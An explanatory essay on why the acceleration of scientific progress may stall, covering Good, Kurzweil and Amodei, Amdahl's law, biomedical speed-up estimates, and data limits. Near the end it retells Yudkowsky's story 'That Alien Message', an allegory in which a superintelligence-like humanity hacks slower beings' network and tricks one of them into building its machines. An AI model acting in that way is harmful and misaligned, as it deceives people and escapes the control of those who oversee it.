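# Limits to the speed of scientific and technological progress, and why acceleration may stall

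## The claim of unbounded progress and what a stall would mean

Scientific and technological progress is the growth over time of what people know about the world and what they can do with that knowledge. Its speed has varied greatly through history, and scholars have long argued about what determines it. Since the 1960s, some writers have claimed that once machines can do research, progress will speed up and yield better machines, and that this cycle will continue without practical limit. Critics answer that experiments take time no matter who or what runs them, that nature does not get simpler as science advances, and that the acceleration must therefore eventually end. The dispute involves three questions that are easily confused, and answering yes to one does not settle the next: whether progress can become faster than it is now, whether it can keep getting faster, and whether it can become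 effectively unbounded.

### Good, Kurzweil and Amodei

The statistician I. J. Good gave the shortest version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good (1962) had already applied the same reasoning to science as a whole. He proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, then a baby Newton. Once that machine had been taught how it was built and asked to design a larger and more economical one, he expected "an explosive development in science".

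Good's deduction doesn't specify how much each machine improves on the last or how long it takes to build, so his premises allow progress either to level off or to grow without limit. If each new machine adds half as much ability as the one before it added, the gains 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never sum to more than 2, and ability approaches a fixed level even if the improvements never end. If each machine instead doubles the ability of its predecessor and takes half as long to build, infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. Many writers have since questioned Good's confidence, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in his own treatment of the problem.

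In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil based the claim on history. He argued that technology, like biological evolution, uses the products of each stage to make the next, so its pace rises exponentially. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles about every ten years, and forecast about 20,000 years of progress in the 21st century, measured at the rate of the year 2000. Applying the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade gives a similar figure, 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years, while a rate that rises smoothly gives about 14,800. Half of the total falls in the last decade, so the forecast depends on ten doublings in a row.

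Kurzweil also proposed a mathematical model for computing. Computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to W, the knowledge of how to build computers, and W grows at a rate proportional to V. This gives dW/dt ∝ W, so knowledge grows exponentially. He then let spending on computing, N, grow exponentially as well, so that dW/dt ∝ N × W and the percentage growth rate of knowledge rises with N. His evidence was a series of 49 calculators and computers, whose speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. However, growth is faster than exponential in this model only because spending keeps rising, and spending on computing cannot outgrow the economy forever.

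Kurzweil recognized that individual technologies reach limits. Progress in shrinking the transistors on a flat chip, for example, follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then leveling off. He held that a new approach takes over each time, and counted five in computing, starting with the machines of the 1890 US census. His case for continued acceleration therefore depends on new approaches continuing to arrive on time. He used the term "Singularity" for change too rapid for unenhanced humans to follow, and stressed that growth rates would remain finite. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves later answered him with the "complexity brake", the claim that the more we understand about a natural system, the harder it becomes to understand it further.

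Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a more modest forecast in 2024. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagined systems smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guessed that they would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He reasoned that perhaps one major discovery a year, typically a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and often long after they first became possible. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Amodei inferred that a shortage of talent limits the rate of such discoveries,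 and that far more talent could multiply it by ten or more.

He rejected the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, and listed five factors that limit what intelligence can do:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at their own pace, hardware takes time to build, and many experiments have to run in sequence because each depends on the last.
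- The need for data. Particle physicists have many theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them. Greater intelligence might help them little, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity, even a very powerful AI could in general predict only slightly further ahead than present computers.
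- Constraints from humans. Laws, rules for clinical trials, habits and governments hold back even technologies that work, among them nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information costs a minimum of energy.

This list matters because it comes from an optimist with commercial reasons to leave it out. Amodei expected most of the constraints to soften with time, for example as researchers learn from cell cultures what once required live animals. He treated only the physical laws as absolute.

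Amodei was "very skeptical" of 100 years of progress in one year, yet open to 1,000 years in 5 to 10. The second averages 100 to 200 years of progress per calendar year, at least as fast as the pace he doubted. The two views are consistent only if progress is limited mainly by a delay, not by a cap on its rate. In that case, a certain number of experiments, each with a minimum duration, must run in order before a great many projects can deliver at once. It is much harder to say whether research outside a few favourable fields works this way, and Amodei's evidence comes almost wholly from biology.

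By September 2026, Amodei was calling for a slower pace of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Despite this sharp acceleration in software, he still expected AI to take 5 to 10 years, not months, to cure most major diseases, which is consistent with his own list of limits.

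### The research loop

All three authors describe a process that uses its results to produce further results. The research loop is that process broken into steps:

1. Researchers form a hypothesis.
2. They design a test of it.
3. They gather data, by experiment or observation.
4. They analyse the data.
5. They check the result: they look for errors, repeat the work, or show that an invention functions and is safe.
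6. They and others build on it, and the next hypothesis starts from there.

The steps of medical research vary enormously in length. An idea may come in an afternoon or, as with CRISPR, after a quarter of a century. Growing cells takes days or weeks, animal experiments often take months, and studies of long-term outcomes in people can take decades. A machine that reasons quickly directly shortens the time needed to form hypotheses, design tests and analyse results, but it speeds up data collection only where it finds a better measurement or makes one unnecessary. Amodei replies that we should picture AI as a "virtual biologist" that runs the whole process, directing robots and human assistants and inventing new methods, and that those who think of it as a tool for analysing data have misread the proposal. This fairly answers the objection that AI only analyses data others collect, but it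 doesn't address how long biological processes take, such as ageing in mice.

Results also vary in how much they help later research. A new microscope speeds up many later projects, while a cancer drug that extends survival by a few months helps patients but does little for the next experiment. Good's loop is the extreme case, in which the product is itself a researcher and every improvement goes straight back into research.

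### Three curves that start alike

A speed-up is a one-time rise in the rate of progress, for example from one year's worth of results per year to ten. Acceleration means that the rate keeps rising. Growth is explosive when its percentage rate also keeps rising. Three simple models illustrate the difference. In each, A is the level of technology and initially grows by 2% a year.

With constant growth of 2% a year, dA/dt = 0.02A and A = A₀e^(0.02t). The yearly gain rises as A rises, so this counts as acceleration, but each doubling still takes about 35 years.

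Now suppose that dA/dt = A². The percentage growth rate is then A itself, so technology that is twice as advanced grows at twice the percentage rate. Rewriting the equation as dA/A² = dt and integrating gives 1/A₀ − 1/A = t, and therefore

A = A₀ / (1 − A₀t).

The denominator falls to zero at t = 1/A₀, where A becomes infinite. With A₀ = 0.02, which yields the initial 2%, that happens in year 50. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, and the next 6.25. No real quantity can become infinite, so the equation must fail before year 50, and the practical issue is how long before.

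The S-shaped curve obeys dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), where K is a ceiling. Here K is four times the starting level, and k is about 0.0267 so that growth again begins at 2%. The yearly gain rises until about year 41, when A is halfway to the ceiling, and shrinks afterwards. Setting the starting level to 100 gives these values:

| Year | Constant percentage growth | dA/dt = A² | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|---|
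| 5 | 110.5 | 111.1 | 110.3 |
| 10 | 122 | 125 | 121 |
| 20 | 149 | 167 | 145 |
| 40 | 223 | 500 | 197 |
| 49 | 266 | 5,000 | 221 |
| 100 | 739 | none | 331 |

After five years the three levels are within 1% of one another, and after ten years within about 3%. Few measures of technology are precise enough to tell them apart. Kurzweil argued that people underestimate the future because a short stretch of an exponential looks like a straight line. It also looks like the lower half of an S-curve, so anyone who extends an exponential should be wary.

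In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) granted that Anthropic's public models alone were consistent with a one-time jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress. He thought data from the company's unreleased models ruled this out.

### Ways to stall

A stall is the end of acceleration, and it can happen in three ways. A large speed-up may never come because some slow step holds back the rest of the loop, so faster reasoning makes little difference. A speed-up may come and then level off, leaving progress fast but steady. Or progress may accelerate for a time and then slow down again, for instance because researchers have used up the easier discoveries or funds run short.

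These outcomes differ widely. Over 20 calendar years, progress at 1.5 times today's rate would produce what would take 30 years at today's rate, and progress at ten times today's rate would produce 200 years' worth. If the rate climbed evenly from one to ten times today's over the first decade and fell evenly back to one over the second, the total would be 110 years' worth. Amodei's forecast for biology could come true in full if progress sped up tenfold and never accelerated again. Kurzweil's forecast would require a much higher rate, because a century at ten times today's rate would produce 1,000 years' worth of progress, a twentieth of what he predicted.

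People may also slow the loop on purpose. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human help. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help improve later ones, and Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days. Good's argument assumes no delay between obtaining a result and building on it, and such a rule adds one.

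### Why progress is hard to measure

Telling a stall from continued acceleration requires a measure of progress, and the usual measures can move in different directions. The number of papers rises when more people publish or when researchers split their findings into smaller pieces. The number of patents can rise because of a change in the law or in corporate strategy, without any change in invention, and many useful ideas are never patented. Capability tests come closer to measuring what a technology can do, but they cover tasks that are easy to score. Output per person captures what reaches the economy, but it also depends on investment and schooling, responds late to new inventions, and omits benefits that have no price.

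Even within one company the gap can be wide. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged in 2021–2025. That November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of the same company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees with access to the strongest internal model judged themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's benchmark scores were growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the employees' answers very weak evidence, partly because individual gains don't produce equal gains for the whole company. METR also had doubts about the benchmark figure, because the index covers easily verified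 tasks and the earlier rate may have been unusually low.

Kurzweil's law has a similar problem. His broad claim counts paradigm shifts, which have no natural unit, and anyone listing them today will remember recent ones in more detail than ancient ones. His figures for computing are much firmer, but they measure speed per dollar, which is only an input to most of what people want from computers. If a machine's usefulness for some task grows with the logarithm of its speed, an exponential rise in speed produces only a linear rise in usefulness.

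## How the slowest step sets the pace of research

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a computer would help less than many engineers hoped, because parts of most programs have to run one step at a time. The formula now called Amdahl's law applies to any process whose steps follow one another, including the research loop. If a machine did a scientist's reasoning a hundred times faster, the whole project might become only three times faster.

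### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes a time T, and a share p of that time goes to work that a machine can do s times faster. That work used to take pT and now takes pT/s. The rest still takes (1 − p)T. Dividing the old total, T, by the new one gives the overall speed-up:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero, and S approaches 1/(1 − p) but never exceeds it. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, illustrates this with a job in which writing a candidate design takes 20% of the time. A tool that writes the design 20 times faster makes the whole job only 1.235 times faster, and an infinitely fast tool would make it 1.25 times faster.

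When several steps speed up by different amounts, the formula for the overall speed-up becomes S = 1/(w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + …), as *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) derives. Each w is a step's share of the original time, and each s is that step's speed-up. The step with the largest term in the sum is the bottleneck. If experiments take half of a project's time and don't get faster, speeding up everything else a hundredfold makes the project about twice as fast.

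The turbulence researcher Karthik Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applied the law to whole fields. He guessed that AI could address 90% of what holds back pure mathematics, which would allow at most a tenfold speed-up. For commercial aviation he guessed 30%, which would allow at most a speed-up of about 1.4 times, because engineers would still have to build prototypes, run thousands of hours of tests, satisfy regulators and set up factories. Small errors in these guesses matter more when the share is high. Raising the share from 30% to 40% increases the maximum speed-up only from 1.4 to 1.7 times, while raising it from 90% to 99% increases it from 10 to 100 times. Anyone who forecasts a very large speed-up therefore needs to know a great deal about the small part of the work that stays slow. Economists similarly argue that the tasks machines cannot do come to limit the growth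 of whole economies.

### Throughput and latency

Latency is how long one experiment takes, and throughput is how many experiments finish in a given time. A thousand laboratories have a thousand times the throughput of one, but a three-month experiment still takes three months.

Extra laboratories speed up a discovery only if some of the experiments can run at the same time. Suppose researchers want to test 40 drug candidates for three months each. One laboratory testing them in turn needs ten years, while 40 laboratories need three months. But if the researchers need the result of each experiment to design the next, the 40 experiments take ten years no matter how many laboratories are available. With unlimited laboratories, a project takes as long as its longest chain of dependent steps.

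*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) uses this reasoning to explain why Amodei expected a century of progress in biology to take 5 to 10 years and not 5 to 10 months. The insights that connect one phase of routine work to the next have to come in order, and adding AI agents doesn't shorten the sequence. In Liang's model, the slow serial part is human judgement. For some fraction of decisions, an AI agent can't infer what people want, so people have to specify it, check the output and correct mistakes. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task without error only 37% of the time. In Liang's simulations, a more capable agent cut the human effort per decision by more than half, but total human effort still grew in proportion to the size of the task.

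These simulations only show what follows from Liang's assumptions, as he acknowledges, and he lists conditions under which those assumptions would fail. Human effort would grow much more slowly if agents learned while doing a task, and the model does not cover an agent that needs no human direction, such as the ultraintelligent machine that Good imagined. That machine would remove the human bottleneck, but it would still have to wait for the results of one experiment before designing the next.

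In a well-known reply to Amdahl, the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with bigger computers tend to take on bigger problems instead of solving the old ones faster. Laboratories could similarly run many more projects at once. Each project would take as long as before, but total output would rise, and Amdahl's law does not limit how far it could rise.

Latency matters more when results feed back into research, because parallel projects cannot build on each other's results until they finish. If each generation of results takes at least a year, there can be at most ten generations in ten years. Any minimum latency, however short, therefore rules out the version of Good's argument in which progress becomes infinite at a fixed date. It doesn't rule out very fast growth, since ability could still double with each generation.

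### An estimate for biomedical research

In August 2025, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues at the Medical University of Vienna published *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* They divided a research project into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publication. Eight are mainly cognitive, and one, carrying out experiments, is physical.

They then did a scoping review, a broad survey of published research on a question, covering the five years up to March 2025. They found 20 estimates, from 16 publications, of how much AI or automation had sped up a task. Ordinary uses of AI mostly brought less than a threefold gain: 1.3 times for consulting, 1.7 for professional writing and 2.2 for programming, the last from GitHub's own report on its product. Reported gains were far larger for systems designed to automate a task completely. One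 wrote Wikipedia-style articles on scientific topics in 8 minutes each, while human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours. Another took about 8 hours to complete a cycle of purely computational research that normally takes 7 to 14 weeks.

The team assumed from the lower group that current AI can double the speed of both cognitive and physical work, and from the upper group that a future AI working with little or no supervision could speed up cognitive work 100 times and physical work 25 times. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2026) call these factors conservative in the peer-reviewed version of the paper, since 100 is below even the lowest figure for cognitive work in the upper group.

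But the evidence behind the higher factors is thin. The upper cognitive group contains only three studies, none of which covers a project with laboratory work. Of the 12 physical figures, three come from one protein-engineering study. One of these is based on the six months its automated laboratory actually took, compared with the usual 6 to 12, and the other two are estimates of what better planning and continuous operation could achieve. A company that rents out automated laboratories supplied two more figures about its own service, and another comes from a PhD student's anecdote about repeating years of work in a week. People also publish their successes more readily than their failures, as the team recognized.

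Some of the speed-up in physical experiments comes from running many samples at once. A robotic chemist ran 688 experiments in 8 days. A person would need 344 days at half a day each, hence the review's figure of a roughly 40-fold speed-up. The robot handled 16 samples in parallel, and working faster and through the night accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.7. A project that needs hundreds of independent samples gets the full benefit, but running samples in parallel does little for a project that needs 20 experiments in sequence.

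To estimate the length of a whole project, the team used a simple formula:

total time = compressible time / acceleration factor + non-compressible time.

The last term covers waiting that no skill or computing power shortens, such as the growth of cells, animals or tumours. This is Amdahl's law measured in months. Their example is a hypothetical 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of physical work, of which 3 months are fixed. Its length in months depends on both factors:

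| | Physical work at today's speed | Physical work 2× faster | Physical work 25× faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work at today's speed | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Cognitive work 2× faster | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Cognitive work 100× faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

At the highest factors, the cognitive work shrinks to 0.24 months and the compressible laboratory work to 0.36 months. Adding the 3 fixed months gives 3.6 months, a tenfold speed-up. The fixed part grows from 8% of the project's duration to 83%. Infinitely fast machines would still leave 3 months, so the speed-up can't exceed 36/3 = 12. Making the rest of the work another ten times faster would shorten the project only from 3.6 to 3.06 months.

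The formula also shows how acceleration would end. Suppose machines take over all 33 compressible months and double in speed every year. After n years, the project runs 12/(1 + 11 × 2⁻ⁿ) times as fast as it did originally, which gives an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 12. The speed-up reaches 1.8 after one year, then 3.2, 5.1, 7.1, 8.9 and 10.2, with the largest yearly gain in the fourth year. Research accelerates at first and then levels off at a high speed, even though the machines keep improving exponentially.

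These results depend on the length of the fixed part, which the team set at 3 months for illustration. If it were 6 months, the ceiling would be 6. A project that follows patients for years would have a ceiling close to 1.

### Ethics committees, journals and eight researchers

The example treats ethical approval and publication as cognitive work that can become 100 times faster, but both now consist mostly of waiting. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite averages of 50 to 138 days for ethics approval and 199 days from posting a preprint (a version not yet peer reviewed) to publication. Journals take between 91 and 639 days from submission to publication. Peer review took 17 weeks in one study, although reviewers spend about six hours on each review in each round.

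If 199 days of the hypothetical project stayed as they are, even the most capable AI would shorten the project only to about 10 months, making it 3.6 times faster instead of 10. But unlike the growth of a tumour, this delay is one that journals could shorten considerably, because manuscripts receive six hours of work in 17 weeks and spend nearly all of that time waiting for someone to read them. Other researchers can also start building on a preprint before a journal accepts it.

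The team then asked eight senior biomedical researchers each to consider a project they had led and published in a prominent journal. These projects had taken 72 months on average, twice as long as the hypothetical one, and cognitive tasks made up 73% of the time. Experiments took about 20 months, publication 14 and data analysis 12.

When asked whether the highest factors were realistic for their own project, all seven respondents who answered on experimental design thought 100-fold was too high, as did seven of eight on generating hypotheses. Seven of eight thought 25-fold was too high for carrying out experiments. Respondents were more willing to believe that administrative tasks could speed up greatly. Four of seven found a 100-fold gain plausible for ethics approval, four of eight for preparing manuscripts, and three of eight for publication.

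They disagreed about biological and physical time, the limit that matters most in the formula. Three considered it a crucial constraint, while one called it minor and another insignificant. One of the three explained that taking blood from 200 people "simply takes a definite time". Another had studied an effect three months after an intervention, so the research question itself required the wait. They agreed most about the scientific community's ability to assimilate new tools and findings, which all eight rated as at least a moderate limit.

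Eight researchers can't represent biomedical science, and the team warned of selection bias. The eight researchers had also seen the published speed-ups before answering, which may have influenced them. Their answers suggest that the tenfold result is optimistic for projects like theirs, but they don't show by how much, because the survey didn't ask what factor they would have chosen instead.

Newer systems have widened the gap between how fast AI can reason and how slowly research projects move. Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that Co-Scientist, from Google DeepMind, and Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, took hours to review literature, form hypotheses and interpret data, which would take a team weeks or months. But Blekhman sees no sign of AI's effect in the productivity statistics.

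### What stays scarce when reasoning is cheap

As one step gets faster, another becomes the bottleneck. Nathan DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, asks where the bottleneck would go if machines did nearly every computer-based scientific task better, faster and more cheaply than people. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, takes this as a premise and doesn't argue for it. Hypotheses, software and analyses would then cost little compared with the experiments needed to test them. He calls this change the scarcity inversion and expects four things to remain scarce:

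- Selection: choosing which questions and proposals deserve further work.
- Physical access: getting time on instruments, along with materials and opportunities to observe.
- Validation: working out which claims the evidence supports, and how strongly.
- Institutional choice: deciding whether to act on a result, continue funding or accept a risk, and who answers for the decision.

He illustrates this with a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to narrow them to 40. The programme picks six to synthesize, and only two fit into the instrument schedule. If the agents proposed a million compositions, the instruments would still test only two.

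DeBardeleben himself raises the serious objection that machines that reason well should make selection and validation easier too, since choosing experiments and judging evidence both involve reasoning. He accepts this up to a point, but answers that a limit remains because inference can't replace measurements that nobody has made, or the authority and public legitimacy that only an institution can provide.

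This answer works best for physical access. Choosing what to test is difficult mainly because instruments are scarce. With unlimited experiments, there would be little need to choose. As evidence that AI systems still choose badly, DeBardeleben cites a benchmark in which automatic ranking of hypotheses was far from reliable. That may hold back research now, but it matters little if we assume that machines have better judgement than ours.

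Better selection of experiments would also ease the shortage of instruments. If one experiment in ten currently produces something useful, perfect selection could produce up to ten times as many useful results from the same equipment. Once every experiment succeeded, better selection could help only by making each experiment yield more information. Abundant reasoning could therefore greatly speed up research even in fields that depend on scarce instruments, but this source of acceleration would run out.

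Some limits on speed are institutional choices, which people could loosen. DeBardeleben argues that current AI agents can't be accountable in the way people are, since misusing authority has no consequences for an agent's own future. He concludes that a person or institution must take responsibility for serious decisions. A government or company in a hurry might still delegate those decisions to AI, so his argument is a reason for caution more than a fixed limit on speed.

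DeBardeleben's employer would benefit if he is right, because national laboratories own many of the instruments and data that would become more valuable. He makes an exception for mathematics and some of computer science, where the whole loop can run inside a computer. For other fields, he suggests looking for the bottleneck by asking which part of an organization already produces more than the next part can absorb. He reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work, but cautions that this doesn't necessarily mean faster progress.

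### When a better method removes a step

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of steps, but researchers also change the list. Hebenstreit and colleagues left out methods that would replace experiments with simulations or reduce the number of experiments needed, because they found these changes too hard to predict. Their ceiling of 12 therefore applies to the project as it is done today. One of the surveyed researchers recalled spending 12 months of experiments on optimizing the wrong thing. An AI that detected the mistake would have saved the whole year, including any part that biology prevents from going faster, but the researcher wasn't sure that an AI with human-level intellect would have detected it.

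Research on protein structure shows how a slow step can be removed. Duraisamy notes that finding a protein's three-dimensional shape used to take an entire PhD thesis. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the protein's amino acid sequence in seconds. A researcher who only needs a good prediction can now skip months or years of laboratory work. Someone applying Amdahl's law to the old method would have assumed that the project could never take less time than those experiments.

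But AlphaFold learned from structures that people had already worked out in the laboratory, which Duraisamy estimates probably took 100,000 PhD-years. That work allowed a later generation to skip the experiments. AlphaFold also solved one well-defined problem, predicting a protein's static structure from its sequence, and much else about proteins remains to be discovered. Removing a step is itself a research project that needs data and testing, and it is most useful where many later projects would otherwise repeat the same work.

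In the Vienna team's example, cutting the fixed time from 3 months to 1 would raise the maximum speed-up from 12-fold to 36-fold. Even with infinitely fast machines, a hundredfold speed-up would require less than 11 days of fixed time. For acceleration to continue, researchers would have to keep removing or shortening slow steps, and some of these are hard to replace. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* reports that simulations and cells in a dish can't yet capture how several organ systems work together, so researchers still need living animals and have to wait for their tumours to grow.

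## How fast data can be gathered from the world

Latency, throughput and scarcity can each limit how fast researchers gather data. Latency is the time an experiment takes to produce a result, such as the wait for a mouse's tumour to grow. Throughput is limited by the number of instruments and laboratories available. Scarcity is a limit when the event or specimen being studied is rare. More money usually buys more throughput, but it seldom shortens an experiment that follows an animal through its life, and it can't make stars explode more often.

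### Throughput, latency and scarcity

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva, need data faster than the machine can supply it. Bunches of protons cross in it up to 40 million times a second, but only about one collision in a billion produces a Higgs boson, the particle the LHC is best known for finding. There is only one LHC, and CERN scheduled a shutdown from mid-2026 to 2030 to upgrade it. During those four years, neither human nor AI theorists can get new collisions from it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, note that such facilities take years to build and that researchers already compete hard for time on them. AI systems with theories to test would join the same queue, much as AI researchers now compete for computing power.

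Throughput is often much easier to raise where experiments are small and similar. Ding (2026), in *Scaling Science*, cites Tsuboyama and colleagues, who obtained about 776,000 usable measurements of how stable proteins are in their folded shape. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the cost of reading a complete human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude. A measurement that once took a huge international project is now routine.

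Research on ageing is limited mainly by how long each experiment takes. Laboratory mice usually live two to three years, so a team that needs the result of each lifespan experiment to design the next can finish about four in a decade. Using 10,000 mice instead of 100 makes the result more reliable but doesn't produce it any sooner. The roundworm *C. elegans* lives about three weeks, so a team could run more than 170 experiments in a row in a decade, but a drug that prolongs a worm's life may do nothing for people. Climate scientists can wait even longer, because they conventionally describe a region's climate by averaging its weather over 30 years. Comparing one average with the next therefore takes decades of observation, unless tree rings or ice cores already hold the record.

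Scarcity is the hardest of the three to overcome by spending more. In 1987, detectors caught about two dozen neutrinos, nearly massless particles, from a star that had exploded in a neighbouring galaxy. Physicists have since built detectors that would catch thousands from an explosion in our own galaxy, but they have to wait for a star to explode. As DeBardeleben notes, researchers get only one chance to make some observations.

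### Ten times the precision, a hundred times the data

Many scientific questions turn on small differences, and there the value of extra data falls quickly. Suppose that each measurement scatters around the true value with a standard deviation σ, and that the errors are independent. The variance of the sum of n measurements is then nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The typical error of the average is the square root of this:

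error = σ/√n.

Statistical error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so ten times the precision takes 100 times the data. CERN designed its upgrade of the Large Hadron Collider to collect about ten times as much data over the collider's lifetime as originally planned. More than a decade of extra running would shrink the statistical errors by a factor of only √10, or about 3.2.

The rate of data collection limits the acceleration of progress as well as its speed, because exponential gains in precision require even faster exponential growth in data. If data arrive at a steady rate, an experiment needs 100 years to become ten times as precise as it was after one year. To halve the error every year, researchers would have to quadruple their total data every year. After ten years, they would need about a million times as much as they started with.

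A better instrument can reduce the number of measurements needed, because cutting the random error in each measurement tenfold improves the precision of the average as much as taking a hundred times as many measurements. But averaging reduces only random errors. If every measurement comes from the same badly calibrated instrument, taking more of them brings the average closer to the wrong value. Some discoveries also need hardly any statistics. For example, one living specimen is enough to show that a species isn't extinct.

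### Why thought cannot replace a missing measurement

Suppose that measurements at x = 0, 1 and 2 give the values 0, 1 and 2. The line y = x fits them perfectly, but so do infinitely many curves. One is y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2), because the added term is zero at all three points. Choosing between the line and this curve requires another measurement, such as one at x = 3, where the line gives 3 and the curve gives 9.

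Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, makes the point general. For two theories T₁ and T₂ and data D,

P(T₁|D) / P(T₂|D) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(D|T₁) / P(D|T₂)].

The left side is the odds between the theories after seeing the data. The first bracket is the odds before seeing the data, and the second is the ratio of the probabilities the two theories gave the data. If both theories made the data equally probable, the second bracket is 1 and the odds keep whatever preference one had beforehand, for instance for the simpler theory.

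Such preferences are often right, but they have also misled astronomers. In 1846, astronomers found Neptune close to where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated it would be from its pull on Uranus. He later proposed another unseen planet, near the Sun, to explain a small drift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it doesn't exist. The drift is an effect of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Le Verrier was just as brilliant the second time, and astronomers could find out which of his planets was real only by looking.

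DeBardeleben describes an experiment in which Pal and colleagues let an AI system extend a network of concepts for up to 2,000 rounds without new data. After a few hundred rounds, its new concepts no longer took it further from where it had started, although it kept finding new links between them. A more capable system might have gone further, so the experiment offers a little evidence that a machine can get stuck without new data, but doesn't prove that every reasoner would.

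Scientists can still learn a great deal by reasoning. They can work out where two theories differ, and so which measurement to make, or realize that somebody made the decisive measurement years ago. People have long disagreed about how much reasoning can achieve.

### Kelly against Yudkowsky

In the blog post *Thinkism* (2008), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued that intelligence alone cannot solve problems. He wrote that nobody can learn how cells age just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider. He was responding to a scenario in which a superhuman AI works out protein folding in a few hours, orders custom proteins by email and has working nanotechnology within days. Simulations could run fast, he argued, but checking them against real cells would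 take as long as the cells themselves take to change. He expected AI to speed up discovery, perhaps a lot, but not to make it instant. Kelly (2017) listed the belief that superintelligence could solve most of our problems among five assumptions for which he saw no evidence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story "That Alien Message", also from 2008, suggests the opposite. (Rational Animations released a film version in 2024.) In the story, stars begin to flicker, transmitting one bit per second. Over seven weeks they send about 4.2 million bits, which form a picture, and the next picture comes ten years later. From these few pictures, the physicists of an unusually intelligent humanity work out much of the physics of the senders' universe. The senders think slowly and are rather unintelligent. Within three of the aliens' days, humanity gets into their computer network, reads a handful of their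 physics papers, tricks one of them into mixing some proteins, and builds its own machines there.

In Yudkowsky's story, the humans stand for an AI, and the moral is that even Einstein used data very inefficiently. Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, though perhaps not as the most likely theory, by the third frame.

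His theoretical point is sound. An ideal yes/no observation rules out half of the remaining possibilities, so 30 such observations can single out one hypothesis among a billion. A reasoner who rules out only a quarter each time needs 72, and one who rules out 1% needs about 2,060. If human scientists are closer to the 1% case, a much better reasoner could need only a small fraction of their data. The dispute largely depends on how much human scientists rule out with each observation, which nobody has measured.

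History offers some support. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, observes that the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet the first well-documented flight with people on board was in 1783. The idea was missing, as it was during the long delay before anyone edited genes with CRISPR.

The falling apple is a much weaker example. The physicist who blogs as titotal argued that a few frames of it can't even establish Newton's law, under which all masses attract one another. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about 1.3 millionths of a millimetre towards the other in ten seconds, far too little for a webcam to detect. (titotal's own figure for their acceleration is about ten times too low, which slightly overstates the case.) A light breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than this attraction does. The video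 would fit equally well with a camera in an accelerating spaceship, or with a ground that pulls everything down at the same rate. Henry Cavendish could measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s only because he had heavy lead balls, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

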